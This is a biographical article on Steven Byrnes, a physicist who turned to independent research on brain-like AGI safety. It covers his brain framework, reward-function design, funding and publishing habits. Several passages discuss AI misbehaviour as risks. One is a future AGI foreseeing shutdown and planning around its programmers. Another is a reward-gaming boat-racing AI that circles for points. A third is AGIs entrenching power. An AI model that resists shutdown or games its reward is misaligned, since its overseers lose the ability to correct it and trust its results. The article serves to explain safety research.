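# Steven Byrnes' Mid-Career Move from Physics to Independent Research on Brain-Like AGI Safety

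## A physicist takes up AGI safety as a hobby, to early 2021

Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who lives in the Boston area and researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and do the full range of what people do. He took up the subject as a hobby around 2019, while working at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory. He has pursued it full-time since March 2021, first on a grant and, since August 2022, as an employee of the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. He specializes in brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that learns and thinks by principles similar to those of the human brain.

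Byrnes' case is worth studying for people considering a similar move. He had no degree in computer science or neuroscience, was about twelve years past his first degree, and did not go back to university or join an AI company. He read and wrote posts on LessWrong, a public forum where many people in AI safety publish, and was eventually paid to do more of this work. Others have since built on the results. For example, the essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, in the magazine Asterisk, takes its central idea from his division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that sets the goals. Still, this is one career, most of what is known about it comes from his own posts and interviews, and his record before the move was very unusual.

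### The problem he took up

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes reserves the term AGI for systems that could invent science and technology from scratch, found and run organisations, and find another way when a plan fails. He compares them to a new intelligent species, more numerous than humans and more competent in every way. Because such a species could run the world without people, he treats human extinction as a real possibility.

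The technical alignment problem is how to build an AGI with motives people would want it to have. Byrnes asks what code a programmer could write so that the AGI either wants to stay under human control or cares about human welfare for its own sake. He does not think an answer would be enough, because programmers might ignore it and try an idea of their own that fails, or competition might reward whoever runs the more callous systems.

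Byrnes discusses two ways of training AI throughout his work. A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's chatbots and agents, learns first by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward, and the reward function sets how much reward each situation earns. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had a very simple reward function, which gave plus one for a win. Byrnes thinks the brain has something comparable, with positive reward for eating when hungry and negative reward for a stubbed toe. The source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, and so far nobody knows what to put in it. "Maximise the bank account" is obviously bad, and other candidates seem fine at first but turn out to have problems when someone works through the consequences.

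### Physics, 2003–2021

Byrnes came to AGI safety from physics. According to his website, he earned a degree in physics and mathematics at Harvard (2003–2007) and a physics doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley (2007–2012), with a dissertation on solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry. He then worked on thermodynamics and optics as a postdoc in Federico Capasso's applied physics laboratory at Harvard (2012–2015). In high school he was among the winners of the national mathematics and physics olympiads, and his mathematics project won first place nationally in the Siemens Westinghouse science competition.

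Draper hired him in 2015. He worked there on algorithms, simulations and system design for atomic clocks, telescopes, satellites, transistors, navigation, brain-computer interfaces (devices that link neural activity to a machine) and much else. He told Liron Shapira in a podcast interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he also learned a little AI through the job. He has described the overlap with his later work as small.

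The job did show him how engineers make things that have to work. He drew on it in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had accused people worried about AI catastrophe of foolishly rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes says he only did very early design and feasibility work, on dozens of odd system concepts, but he saw how colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's corona. They knew exactly what the device should do and under what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its components, and they designed tests to produce many measurements to compare with those models, so that they would notice unexpected behavior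 even in a device that passed.

In one sense, Byrnes thinks AI developers obviously can't do the same, because nobody can write the specification. A sensor must report some quantity every so many milliseconds within a stated error. But an AGI that founded and ran a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, would be valuable precisely because it did things nobody had yet thought of. Still, the solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the corona, and Byrnes expects that AGIs will likewise have to work the first time they have the chance to entrench their power permanently. He therefore treats the engineers' standards as a bare minimum, and admits that he does not know how to meet them.

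One commenter objected that engineers could at least aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single LLM output against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes answered that a car with that record on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail in cold rain. His answer assumes that the systems that matter will operate in conditions very unlike any safe test, an assumption the commenter need not accept.

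### Wikipedia and cold fusion

Byrnes did unpaid technical writing for well over a decade before he wrote about AI. According to his Wikipedia user page, he was a prolific writer and editor of Wikipedia articles from 2005 to 2018, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. He also drew diagrams and animations for them. One shows a ball on a spring beside the quantum wavefunctions of the same system, and another explains electrical resistance with water pushed through a pipe full of hair. Some were closely related to his day jobs, including a plot of the theoretical efficiency limit of a solar cell and an illustration of a standard measure of how steadily a clock runs.

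Byrnes' other hobby was investigating cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy at around room temperature. Mainstream physics holds that there is no such thing, but Byrnes wanted to check for himself. He read the proponents' papers, worked through their arguments in 29 blog posts over four years, and concluded that the mainstream was right. He says on his website that the blog was also a good excuse to write explanations of quantum optics, nuclear physics, relativistic quantum mechanics and other subjects he enjoyed.

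These four years were close to ideal practice for what came next, even if they only confirmed what any physicist could have told him. He had picked a disputed question outside his own specialism, learned the background as he went, and published his reasoning where strangers could correct it. He had also shown that he could take an unorthodox theory seriously for years without being won over by it, and his next hobby began with another theorist who made very large claims.

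### Hawkins and the one-algorithm cortex

Byrnes knew about the AGI problem for some time before he worked on it. In about 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that far exceed human intelligence. He told Shapira he had thought that this was an AI problem and he was a physicist, so hopefully other people would deal with it. By 2018 or 2019 he had learned some AI at work. He had also finished with cold fusion and wanted a new hobby, which seems to have mattered at least as much. He cut back on Wikipedia to make time for it.

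Byrnes had low expectations. He thought he could at least comment on other people's posts and perhaps write some explanations. He started reading seriously in the field, including the very large output of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. He also wrote a few posts about GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI. Then in 2019 he heard a podcast with Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot handheld computer, who ran Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI.

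Hawkins' pitch concerned the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain in mammals. In humans it makes up roughly three-quarters of the brain and, spread flat, would be a sheet about as big as a dinner napkin and about three millimetres thick. Different regions handle vision, movement, language and planning, but Hawkins argued that they all run the same learning algorithm rather than each having its own specialised machinery. Following a theory that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle put forward in the 1970s, he described the cortex as roughly 150,000 tiny, nearly identical columns. On this view, called cortical uniformity, what a patch of cortex does depends on what it connects to. A patch with input from the eyes learns to see, and one linked to the motor pathways learns to control movement.

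Byrnes wrote up the idea that the cortex runs a single algorithm in July 2019, in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* ("neuromorphic" means modelled on the nervous system). He reported two main kinds of evidence. Different regions of the cortex look alike under the microscope, and people who are blind from birth can use their visual cortex for other things. Tissue that looks the same might still compute differently, but the finding about blind people is harder to explain if visual cortex can only do vision. If one algorithm accounts for everything from eyesight to general relativity, then whoever works it out is a long way towards AGI. Hawkins believed that he already had the right framework, and that once AI researchers took it up they could build machines of human-like intelligence in under 20 years.

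Byrnes accepted the general claim and was wary of the rest. In Hawkins' own theory, each column keeps maps of objects and concepts using grid cells, neurons that help an animal track its position in space. Byrnes explained the arithmetic with a toy example of three groups of 9, 10 and 11 neurons, with one neuron active in each group. Each step to the right moves the activity along by one neuron in every group, returning to the first neuron after the last. Because no two of those numbers share a factor, the combined pattern repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so thirty neurons can label 990 positions. The scheme is ingenious, but it struck him as a workaround for the limits of biology that an AI designer probably wouldn't want to copy.

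In 2019 Byrnes said that he wasn't well placed to judge whether Hawkins was on the right track, that too many people claim to have the secret of the brain, and that he had moved only slightly towards expecting brain-like AGI soon. He was firmer when he talked to Shapira years later. He agreed with Hawkins that the cortex's algorithm differs considerably from deep learning, the method behind LLMs, but he did not think that Hawkins' specific ideas were all sound or that Hawkins was about to solve the problem.

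Byrnes and Hawkins disagreed much more about the danger. Near the end of the podcast, Hawkins emphatically dismissed the idea that AI might threaten human existence. The disagreement bothered Byrnes less than his impression that Hawkins had never heard the arguments from anyone who could explain them properly.

So Hawkins was racing towards brain-like AGI without considering safety. As far as Byrnes could tell, nobody in AGI safety was asking whether Hawkins was right about the cortex, or what it would mean for safety if he was. This gap suited a part-time newcomer because the work required a lot of reading in neuroscience but no laboratory, and he had few competitors.

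### What he wrote before anyone paid him

At first, Byrnes also pursued other ideas. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, from August 2019, he considered what would happen if AGI came out of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, as LLMs do with text. He proposed that under certain constraints such a system could be a safe "oracle", a machine without ambitions that only answers questions. He labelled the post brainstorming, and it replaced his earlier attempt on the same theme. He later added a note saying that the direction no longer excites him.

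His posts about the brain lasted better. They grew out of a doubt he had raised while listening to Hawkins about where instincts come from if the cortex is one general-purpose learner. By that October he had gone through a list of universal human instincts and found nothing inconsistent with a cortex that starts out blank, because older structures deeper in the brain could supply them. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), he described how those structures calculate rewards and send them to the cortex, and argued that other signals pass in both directions.

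Later that year he brought these ideas together in *My computational framework for the brain*, which describes the brain as two subsystems. In this framework, the neocortex and a few supporting structures learn everything from scratch, like a machine-learning model that starts with random weights. They keep models of the world that predict correctly and also those that predict more reward. The brainstem, the hypothalamus and nearby structures, which he then called the subcortex, have circuits already in place and use rewards to steer the first subsystem. He later renamed the two the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. He thought the neocortex was uniform except that the settings of the learning algorithm vary from region to region and the genes lay down a rough wiring diagram, which learning then revises.

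The steering circuits don't understand the world, which makes it hard to explain how they could send the right signals. A man who loses a large bet and cannot repay a loan shark ought to feel bad, but nothing in his brainstem represents a bet, a debt or a loan shark. Byrnes offered two partial answers. First, these older structures have crude senses of their own that can detect a face, a spider or a snake, so they can, for example, reward the cortex for looking at faces. Second, they can monitor the cortex's outputs. If the cortex learns to send a cringe command just before pain arrives, it will send a faint one when the person imagines pain, whether their own or someone else's, and a fixed circuit can respond to that. This would give simple inborn wiring a way to react to another person's suffering.

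Byrnes called the steering question the most important and time-sensitive problem in neuroscience. Anyone who builds an AI on the cortex's principles will need to know how to steer it, and he had found nothing in the literature that treated steering as a problem to solve. He wanted neuroscientists to work out the subcortex first and the cortex second, if at all. He thought they were doing the reverse because the cortex is exciting, commercially promising, and nearest the skull, where instruments can reach it.

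The post is thin as neuroscience. It gives almost no references, and Byrnes said openly that he was painting a picture, not trying to prove it. He has since marked several parts as wrong or doubtful, including the account of how the cortex learns to cringe, and has moved the amygdala from one subsystem to the other. The question the post raised has held up better than its details. In little more than a year, working odd hours around a full-time job, Byrnes had gone from summarising a podcast to naming a problem that he believed nobody else was working on. In March 2021 he announced that a grant had arrived "out of the blue" to pay for a year of the same work.

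## A year of donor funding and the fifteen-post series, 2021–2022

Byrnes announced the grant in a LessWrong post, *Full-time AGI Safety!*, and thanked Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, later founded METR, which evaluates AI models. The centre supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

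In his two-sentence public research plan, Byrnes said he would immerse himself in the latest thinking about what algorithm the human brain runs and apply it to AGI safety and strategy. He also wanted neuroscientists to talk more about what would happen if they worked that algorithm out. He promised no papers and set no milestones in the announcement, but he offered to email the full proposal to anyone who asked.

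### The donor lottery

In a donor lottery, people pay into a common pot for a chance to decide where all of it goes. Someone who puts 5,000 dollars into a 500,000-dollar pot has a 1% chance of directing the whole sum, so on average they still direct 5,000 dollars. But only the winner needs to research grants, and the winner has good reason to spend weeks on it, whereas a 5,000-dollar donation might merit an hour or two. A backer guarantees the full pot, so each person's odds depend only on what they put in. According to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*, Carl Shulman first described the arrangement explicitly in 2016, and he and Paul Christiano ran the first one in early 2017.

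A 500,000-dollar pot also lets a donor pay somebody's salary, whereas with 5,000 dollars most people can only add a little to an existing charity's budget. Barnes won a 500,000-dollar lottery in 2019, and by late 2020 she had recommended a grant of about 40,000 dollars to employ another AI safety researcher, Adam Shimi, for a year. Byrnes' announcement did not give the size of his grant, which does not appear to be public. Shimi's grant suggests the order of magnitude, although a mid-career physicist in Boston may well have needed more.

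The field was small. The Long-Term Future Fund, a committee that gives money to projects meant to improve the long-term future, was an obvious alternative source of money for someone in Byrnes' position. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) listed 27 grants worth 1,650,795 dollars, an average of about 61,000. They included 60,000 dollars for another year of Shimi's research and 35,000 for John Wentworth, who also worked independently. The fund had spent 1.4 million dollars in all of 2020, and Barnes' one lottery prize was more than a third of that.

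Adam Gleave, who wrote up Shimi's grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's doctorate and roughly weekly hour with a mentor reassured him. Byrnes had a doctorate and nearly two years of public posts, but his announcement mentioned no mentor. A committee might still have funded him, but with the lottery he needed to convince only one person, subject to the centre's routine checks, and that person was willing to back very different kinds of research.

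### A background section that grew

In late 2021, Byrnes was writing a technical post when he realised that almost nobody would understand it, because it concerned a detail that made sense only to someone who already shared his terminology and many of his unusual beliefs. He started a background section, which grew into a series of fifteen posts that reorganised and re-explained nearly everything he had worked out since 2019. The series took almost all his working time until May 2022. He published a post every Wednesday from January, as he told readers in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series halfway point* (2022), and estimated that the finished series was as long as a 300-page book.

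The last post appeared about fourteen months after Byrnes announced a one-year grant. He credits Barnes and the lottery with supporting him while he wrote and published the first version, so either the money lasted more than a year or someone extended the grant.

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) is for readers with no background in the subject. The first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, explains how closely an AGI must resemble the brain to count as brain-like. For Byrnes, it counts whether its designers copy the brain's algorithms or reinvent them. They don't have to simulate individual neurons, and he expects them to leave out whatever they can. Some people born without a cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, live independently and hold jobs, so an AGI can probably do without one too. He also warns that a brain-like AGI could have motives unlike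 any human's. The next six posts, on neuroscience, explain how that could happen, and the other eight discuss what to do about it.

### A brain in two parts

The neuroscience refines the two-part framework of 2020, starting with the idea of learning from scratch. Byrnes says a system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only as it learns. By this definition, even a new flash drive learns from scratch, because it holds nothing useful until somebody saves data to it. In the second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he proposes that the whole cortex learns from scratch, along with the cerebellum and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions.

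The cortex and striatum make up roughly 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum roughly 10%. Byrnes estimates that the whole Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90%. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, accounts for the rest and works from birth. For instance, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

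Byrnes rejects the idea that the mind is a blank slate, although people often take this claim to mean that. The genes still supply the learning algorithm and its rough wiring, and what an animal learns may be thoroughly instinctive. He imagines a bird born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It could practise by trial and error until it sounded right, and every bird of the species would end up with the song.

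He also distinguishes learning from scratch from plasticity, the capacity of brain connections to change. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a lasting change in the hypothalamus. Byrnes compares this to a counter that goes up after each win. The circuit stores something about the animal's past, but making the circuit bigger wouldn't let it learn anything else.

### Actor, critic and reward

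Byrnes thinks the two subsystems together run a version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means the system learns to predict what will happen and can use those predictions to plan. For example, someone who knows a lake is cold can decide not to swim without first jumping in. The actor comes up with possible actions and plans, and the critic estimates how much reward each will bring. The reward function then determines the actual reward, and the system uses the difference between the estimated and actual reward to correct the critic. Byrnes places the actor and critic in the brain's Learning Subsystem and the reward function in its Steering Subsystem.

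The difference between what the critic estimated and what happened is called the reward-prediction error. In the standard textbook version:

error = reward now + (discount × estimated value of the next situation) − estimated value of the current situation

The discount makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a hungry person is about to open the fridge and doesn't expect much, so the critic assigns this situation a value of 2. There is cake inside. Seeing it brings no reward yet, but the critic has learned to assign the sight of cake a value of 10, because eating usually follows. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the system corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value of the original situation rises from 2 to 2.7. If there were cake every day, that value would climb towards 9 and the error would shrink towards zero. If the fridge were empty instead,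 with a value of 0, the error would be −2 and the original value would fall from 2 to 1.8.

In this way people come to want things that no innate circuit represents. The brainstem has no concept of a fridge, but it can reward a hungry person for eating, and the value spreads back to whatever usually comes before eating, such as opening the fridge. Byrnes thinks the brain's version of this learning process has features that nobody has yet put into an AI. For example, its critic predicts other things besides reward, such as whether the person is about to need saliva.

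### Why the reward function becomes the safety problem

In Byrnes' view, every human desire comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function, even the desires for friendship and justice, which people tend to think of as products of reason. He points out that a chess program rewarded for losing will become extremely good at losing, and that a reinforcement learner whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never start to fight for justice.

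Programmers who copied the cortex's learning algorithm would therefore get its competence without a human conscience. Byrnes expects the obvious reward functions to produce an AGI that is indifferent to whether people live or die.

Learning from scratch makes it hard to do better. An AGI would build its own concepts during training and store them in an enormous number of unlabelled connections. If it has a concept of human welfare, the programmers don't know where it is stored, so they can't write code that refers to it. They can only reward something they know how to measure, and a clever system may find a way to score well on that measure without doing what they wanted. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles instead of racing because it could collect more points that way.

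Researchers normally fix this sort of problem by turning the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this works well today and will keep working for some time, but will fail once an AGI can plan well enough to foresee that its programmers may turn it off. The AGI will then plan around them as it would around any other obstacle. Until then, the demonstrations would keep getting more impressive, with little sign that anything was wrong.

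The twelfth post describes two approaches. In the first, "Controlled AGI", the developers try to shape more or less directly what the AGI wants. They might aim for an AGI that wants to do whatever its supervisor would like, or one that wants only to design a better solar cell. They then have to deal with the unlabelled tangle, in a system that keeps learning after they release it.

The alternative, "Social-instinct AGI", starts from the innate drives that make people care about one another. Researchers would work out what those drives are and put an edited version into the AGI's reward function. Its great advantage is that billions of people already serve as working examples, and some of them are very kind. However, human social drives also include envy and a desire for status. Byrnes would want to remove these, but he isn't sure they can be cleanly separated from the rest. An AGI with no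 body and no ordinary childhood might also develop differently from a person with the same drives. He wanted people to work on both routes, and chose social instincts as his own main project after finishing the series.

### The dispute over learning from scratch

Byrnes finds it surprisingly hard to tell whether neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, accepts that the cortex does. Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules. The Asterisk essay calls Byrnes' two-part model "a remarkable synthesis", but its author was likely to be sympathetic, having argued since 2016 that evolution built specialised training signals into the brain.

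Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex starts out useless, something else must produce any useful behavior at birth. The psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But Byrnes is wary of experiments on babies. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating an adult or would do the same at anything interesting, including flashing lights.

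He makes a more unusual argument from granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so Byrnes doubts that it could specify exactly which nearby signals each cell receives. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in how their equivalent cells connect. If the mixing is partly random, the genome can't build in what each cell's signal means, so the next stage has to learn it. The argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where the wiring is less clearly random.

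Byrnes says his confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from having assumed it for years while trying to explain all sorts of facts about the brain and behavior, and continually finding explanations he likes. That is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it shouldn't persuade anyone else very much, because an inventive theorist can find satisfying explanations from many starting points.

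A commenter who knew the experimental literature made a good case against him, arguing that edges have been part of the visual world for as long as eyes have existed, so evolution would have little reason to make every animal learn about them from scratch. In experiments on animals whose eyelids had been shut since before they could see, neurons in the visual cortex already responded to edges at particular angles. The commenter added that animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open.

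Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. He thinks they may act as practice data for the cortex. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. That supports Byrnes' hypothesis, since some wiring that looks inborn seems to depend on activity. It also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because he can credit anything an animal can do at birth to either the brainstem or learning in the womb.

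The commenter also doubted that "random starting weights" means anything in an organ that grows, wires itself up and learns all at the same time. Byrnes suggested supposing that programmers someday write code that does what the cortex does, for the same reasons, and asking whether that code might learn from scratch. The commenter agreed that it might, but still wasn't convinced that the real cortex starts without any useful information in its connections.

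Byrnes could be wrong about part of this argument without undermining his conclusion about AI safety. An inborn edge detector would not help a programmer find an AGI's concept of human welfare. His conclusion would be weaker if genes could place such abstract concepts in the cortex, ready for a reward function to refer to, but none of the commenter's evidence shows that they can.

### Revisions, 2024–2026

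Byrnes has continued to correct the series and lists the changes at the end of each post. He made the largest correction to the anatomy in July 2024. Until then, he had assigned 96% of the brain to the Learning Subsystem. He removed the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem. He also removed the thalamus, which helps the cortex learn but has other functions. These changes lowered the figure to "more than 90%" but did not change the safety argument.

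In 2025, Ash Dorsey reformatted the posts as a single document for an academic preprint server. The preprint makes the same argument in fifteen chapters, one for each post, and now runs to 225 pages. Academics who would hesitate to cite a series of blog posts can cite this more conventional format instead.

A new version followed in January 2026, with a fuller survey of who agrees and disagrees about learning from scratch. Byrnes also replied to people who had told him that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, would solve the problem. He supports the research but doubts that it can do that. Even if experts could decipher one of an AGI's concepts, there would be millions more, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check would also fall behind a less careful competitor.

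Other additions deal with LLMs, which had become much better at following instructions since 2022. Byrnes argues that their good behavior is weak evidence about brain-like AGI, because the two learn so differently. He also added a forecast that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he said it could take more or less time.

The series ends with a list of research projects for other people to take up. The 2022 version had seven, and the new version adds an eighth, reward function design, which Byrnes rates four stars out of five. Reinforcement learning researchers have always put far more work into getting systems to maximise a reward function than into deciding what it should reward. Byrnes knows of a few good ideas about what to reward, such as curiosity, and would like to see dozens more.

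## Employment at Astera and the study of social instincts, 2022–2024

Byrnes finished the series in May 2022. That August he joined the Astera Institute after its founder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, offered him a place. He is a research fellow there and still lives in the Boston area. In 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he does "mostly independent reading and research". Astera's *Steve Byrnes* profile describes his job as AGI safety research done mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms.

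At Astera, Byrnes mainly gained time. Barnes' grant was for one year, whereas Astera had supported him for more than three by December 2025. On its *Neuro-AI* page, Astera promises its AI teams that they won't have to raise money, make a profit or publish results. Byrnes' own terms may differ, but he was able to spend much of 2022 to 2024 on a neuroscience problem with no guarantee of an answer. He still depended on a single backer, as he had in 2021, though this one had far more money.

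### An employer that wants to build brain-like AI

Astera also pays people to build the kind of AI that Byrnes worries about. Its earlier team was called Obelisk. In its *AGI Program*, Astera promised to consider safety before releasing code or results, and argued that it would be valuable in itself to learn that one brain-like design is much safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. Andrew Keenan Richardson, an Astera researcher, replied to a critic of the institute's security in a forum comment, writing that Astera published its code but might stop doing so for safety reasons, and that Byrnes worked there on alignment.

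The effort has since grown much larger. In December 2025, Astera committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognizes faces and objects (Astera, 2025). Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised over $1 billion in the coming decade for AGI research based on the brain. George, who came from Google DeepMind, had co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins in 2005.

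Byrnes had already argued with George in public, in a long reply to a podcast interview with George that he published in July 2024. Both men think that the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm and that this may be the key to AGI. George is trying to work out the algorithm, while Byrnes wants to prepare for the day when someone like George succeeds. Byrnes called George brilliant and well-meaning, and wished he would work on how to give an AGI good motives before returning to the cortex.

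McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Byrnes had argued in his reply that further work on the cortex would do almost nothing for alignment, because the drives that make people kind come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. McCaleb lists alignment among the unsolved problems, but the research he describes for George's team is on adaptation, memory and learning from rare rewards.

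Byrnes thanks McCaleb and Astera in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2024, and again in his review of the same name a year later. Neither review discusses Astera's own AGI project, although George arrived only after the second. Sharing an employer with the project could make it awkward for Byrnes to criticize it. It also makes Byrnes, who studies motivation, a colleague of people who may one day need a reward function.

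### A working week

In the second half of 2022, Byrnes spent about 45% of his working time on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. The other research was scattered, and he thought that was fine. It included emails, comments on other people's posts, and essays on whether an AGI might be conscious and whether the world could defend itself against one that got out of control. He finds outreach stressful and doesn't think he is especially good at it, but he makes an exception for neuroscientists because few other people in AI safety are equipped to talk to them. He offered to give a one-hour talk based on the series to anyone, as long as he didn't have to travel.

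He keeps himself organised with to-do lists, wall calendars, checklists and time-tracking software, and a volunteer regularly checks in on his progress. He tried many systems before settling on this one. A long post can still take a while. The reply to George, for example, was his main task on eight working days.

In 2025 he added what he calls "self-dialogues", in which he argues a question out with himself when he is stuck. He also began asking LLMs to check nearly all his finished drafts for typos, unexplained jargon, mistakes and passages to cut. At the end of that year he still thought most of their advice was bad, though some was useful. He used them to write small programs and to find the name of something he could only describe, but not for thinking through new research. He guessed that he relied on them much less than most people in his field.

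Byrnes considers himself well suited to the job. He told Shapira that he hates hands-on work, management and mentoring, is bad at all of them, and doesn't have to do any. He likes arguing patiently about technical points online, which he has done since his Wikipedia days. He hears other independent researchers struggle with parts of the job that come easily to him, and counts himself lucky. Someone equally good at physics who needed colleagues nearby, or who thought best with equipment in front of them, might have been miserable.

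### Publishing on a forum

Byrnes publishes mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical alignment work. He explained why in a 2024 comment on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. He wrote that he couldn't have entered the field or made a fraction of his progress without the two forums. He has sometimes considered journals but always decided against them. He has also thought about moving to Substack, but finds comments on the forums much more useful than those elsewhere, because the readers share a lot of background and he has got to know many of them over the years. He compares these exchanges to the thousands of letters that Darwin and Einstein wrote. In 2023 he gave $3,250 to Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, and expected it to remain his main donation for reducing catastrophic risks.

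In 2025, Byrnes' colleague Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote both. Another reader, Sharmake Farah, questioned him so persistently in comment threads that he wrote two new posts as a result.

Few people in AI safety would find his publishing habits strange. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that the field moves too fast for traditional peer review, and that researchers who expect human-level AI soon resent the time that papers take. That excuse is weaker for Byrnes, who doesn't expect AGI this year or next and whose neuroscience work will probably still be current by the time a journal has reviewed it.

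Some researchers who write for both journals and forums think their colleagues are fooling themselves. They argue that reviewers would quickly reject much forum work because it hasn't been thought through or repeats research the author has never heard of. The usual reply is that a blog post can avoid the field's jargon, may reach as many readers as a typical paper, and takes far less time to write. But these advantages don't address the critics' concern about catching errors. A physicist who taught himself neuroscience is especially likely to miss a relevant literature. Byrnes joked to Shapira that he would fail a neuroscience quiz by giving answers that are wrong according to the textbooks but correct according to him.

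Byrnes has also lost citations by publishing on forums. Several people told him that they wanted to cite his fifteen-post series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, but couldn't or wouldn't put forum posts in a bibliography, which is partly why it now exists as a preprint. At the end of 2024, he expected to turn some of his ideas into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal the following spring. In his account of 2025, he mentions the preprint but no journal paper.

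Byrnes might also choose not to publish some things. In early 2023 a reader asked whether publishing the recipe for human social instincts would help people build AIs that are good at manipulating others. Byrnes thought not, because social instincts affect what someone wants much more than what they can do. Some sociopaths lack the normal instincts but are very skilled with people, much as a mechanic can understand an engine without sympathizing with it. The reader then worried that a careless programmer might put half the recipe into an AGI and create something worse than an indifferent machine, such as one that causes suffering on a huge scale.

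Byrnes replied that, whatever he does, programmers will probably give AGIs motives with some distorted relation to human values, so he would rather they understood what they were doing. He admitted that reasonable people could disagree, and said he would hold back any part of the answer that seemed likely to speed up AGI.

### How could a fixed circuit know about Xiu?

From 2022, Byrnes' main project was understanding how human social instincts work. He wanted to describe them in something close to a computer program that people could follow. It had to fit everyday behavior, make evolutionary sense and be something real neurons could plausibly run. He hopes scientists will eventually be able to use an AGI's innate drives and the experiences it has while learning to predict what it will want as an adult. People could serve as worked examples for that science, but only if researchers know what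 human innate drives are.

Byrnes had raised this difficulty in a 2020 post, using the example of a loan shark. Genetically fixed circuits somehow have to react to the right concepts in the cortex, even though those concepts are learned and unlabelled. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

In his example, Jun tells someone that Xiu thinks they are cute, and the listener feels a small thrill. If Jun had named Fang instead, the listener might have felt something quite different. An inborn detector for faces or voices can't explain this, because the listener sees Jun's face and hears Jun's voice in both cases. Different parts of the cortex handle different kinds of information, which might let a fixed circuit distinguish patterns related to sound from those related to sight. But this doesn't help much with Xiu and Fang, because both are people and the brain stores what it knows about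 them in much the same way.

Byrnes' plan in 2022 had four steps:

- think up plausible theories of how social instincts might work
- read what neuroscientists have found out about the relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem
- try to match the theories to the findings, and repeat
- if several theories survive, work out which experiments would decide between them and get someone to do them

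He spent the rest of that year almost entirely on the reading. He found errors in the neuroscience in his series, but said he had marked nearly all of those parts as speculative and that none of the errors mattered for safety. He already suspected the fourth step would be impossible. If human social instincts differ in important ways from those of rats, the decisive experiments might have to be done on people, and nobody could do them. He thought several plausible theories would still be much better than none.

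A reader of his plans raised a different problem. People seem to care more about beings that are more similar to them: a great deal about other humans, less about apes, even less about farm animals, and not at all about microbes. If so, an AGI with the same social instincts might care about other AGIs and treat humans the way humans treat microbes.

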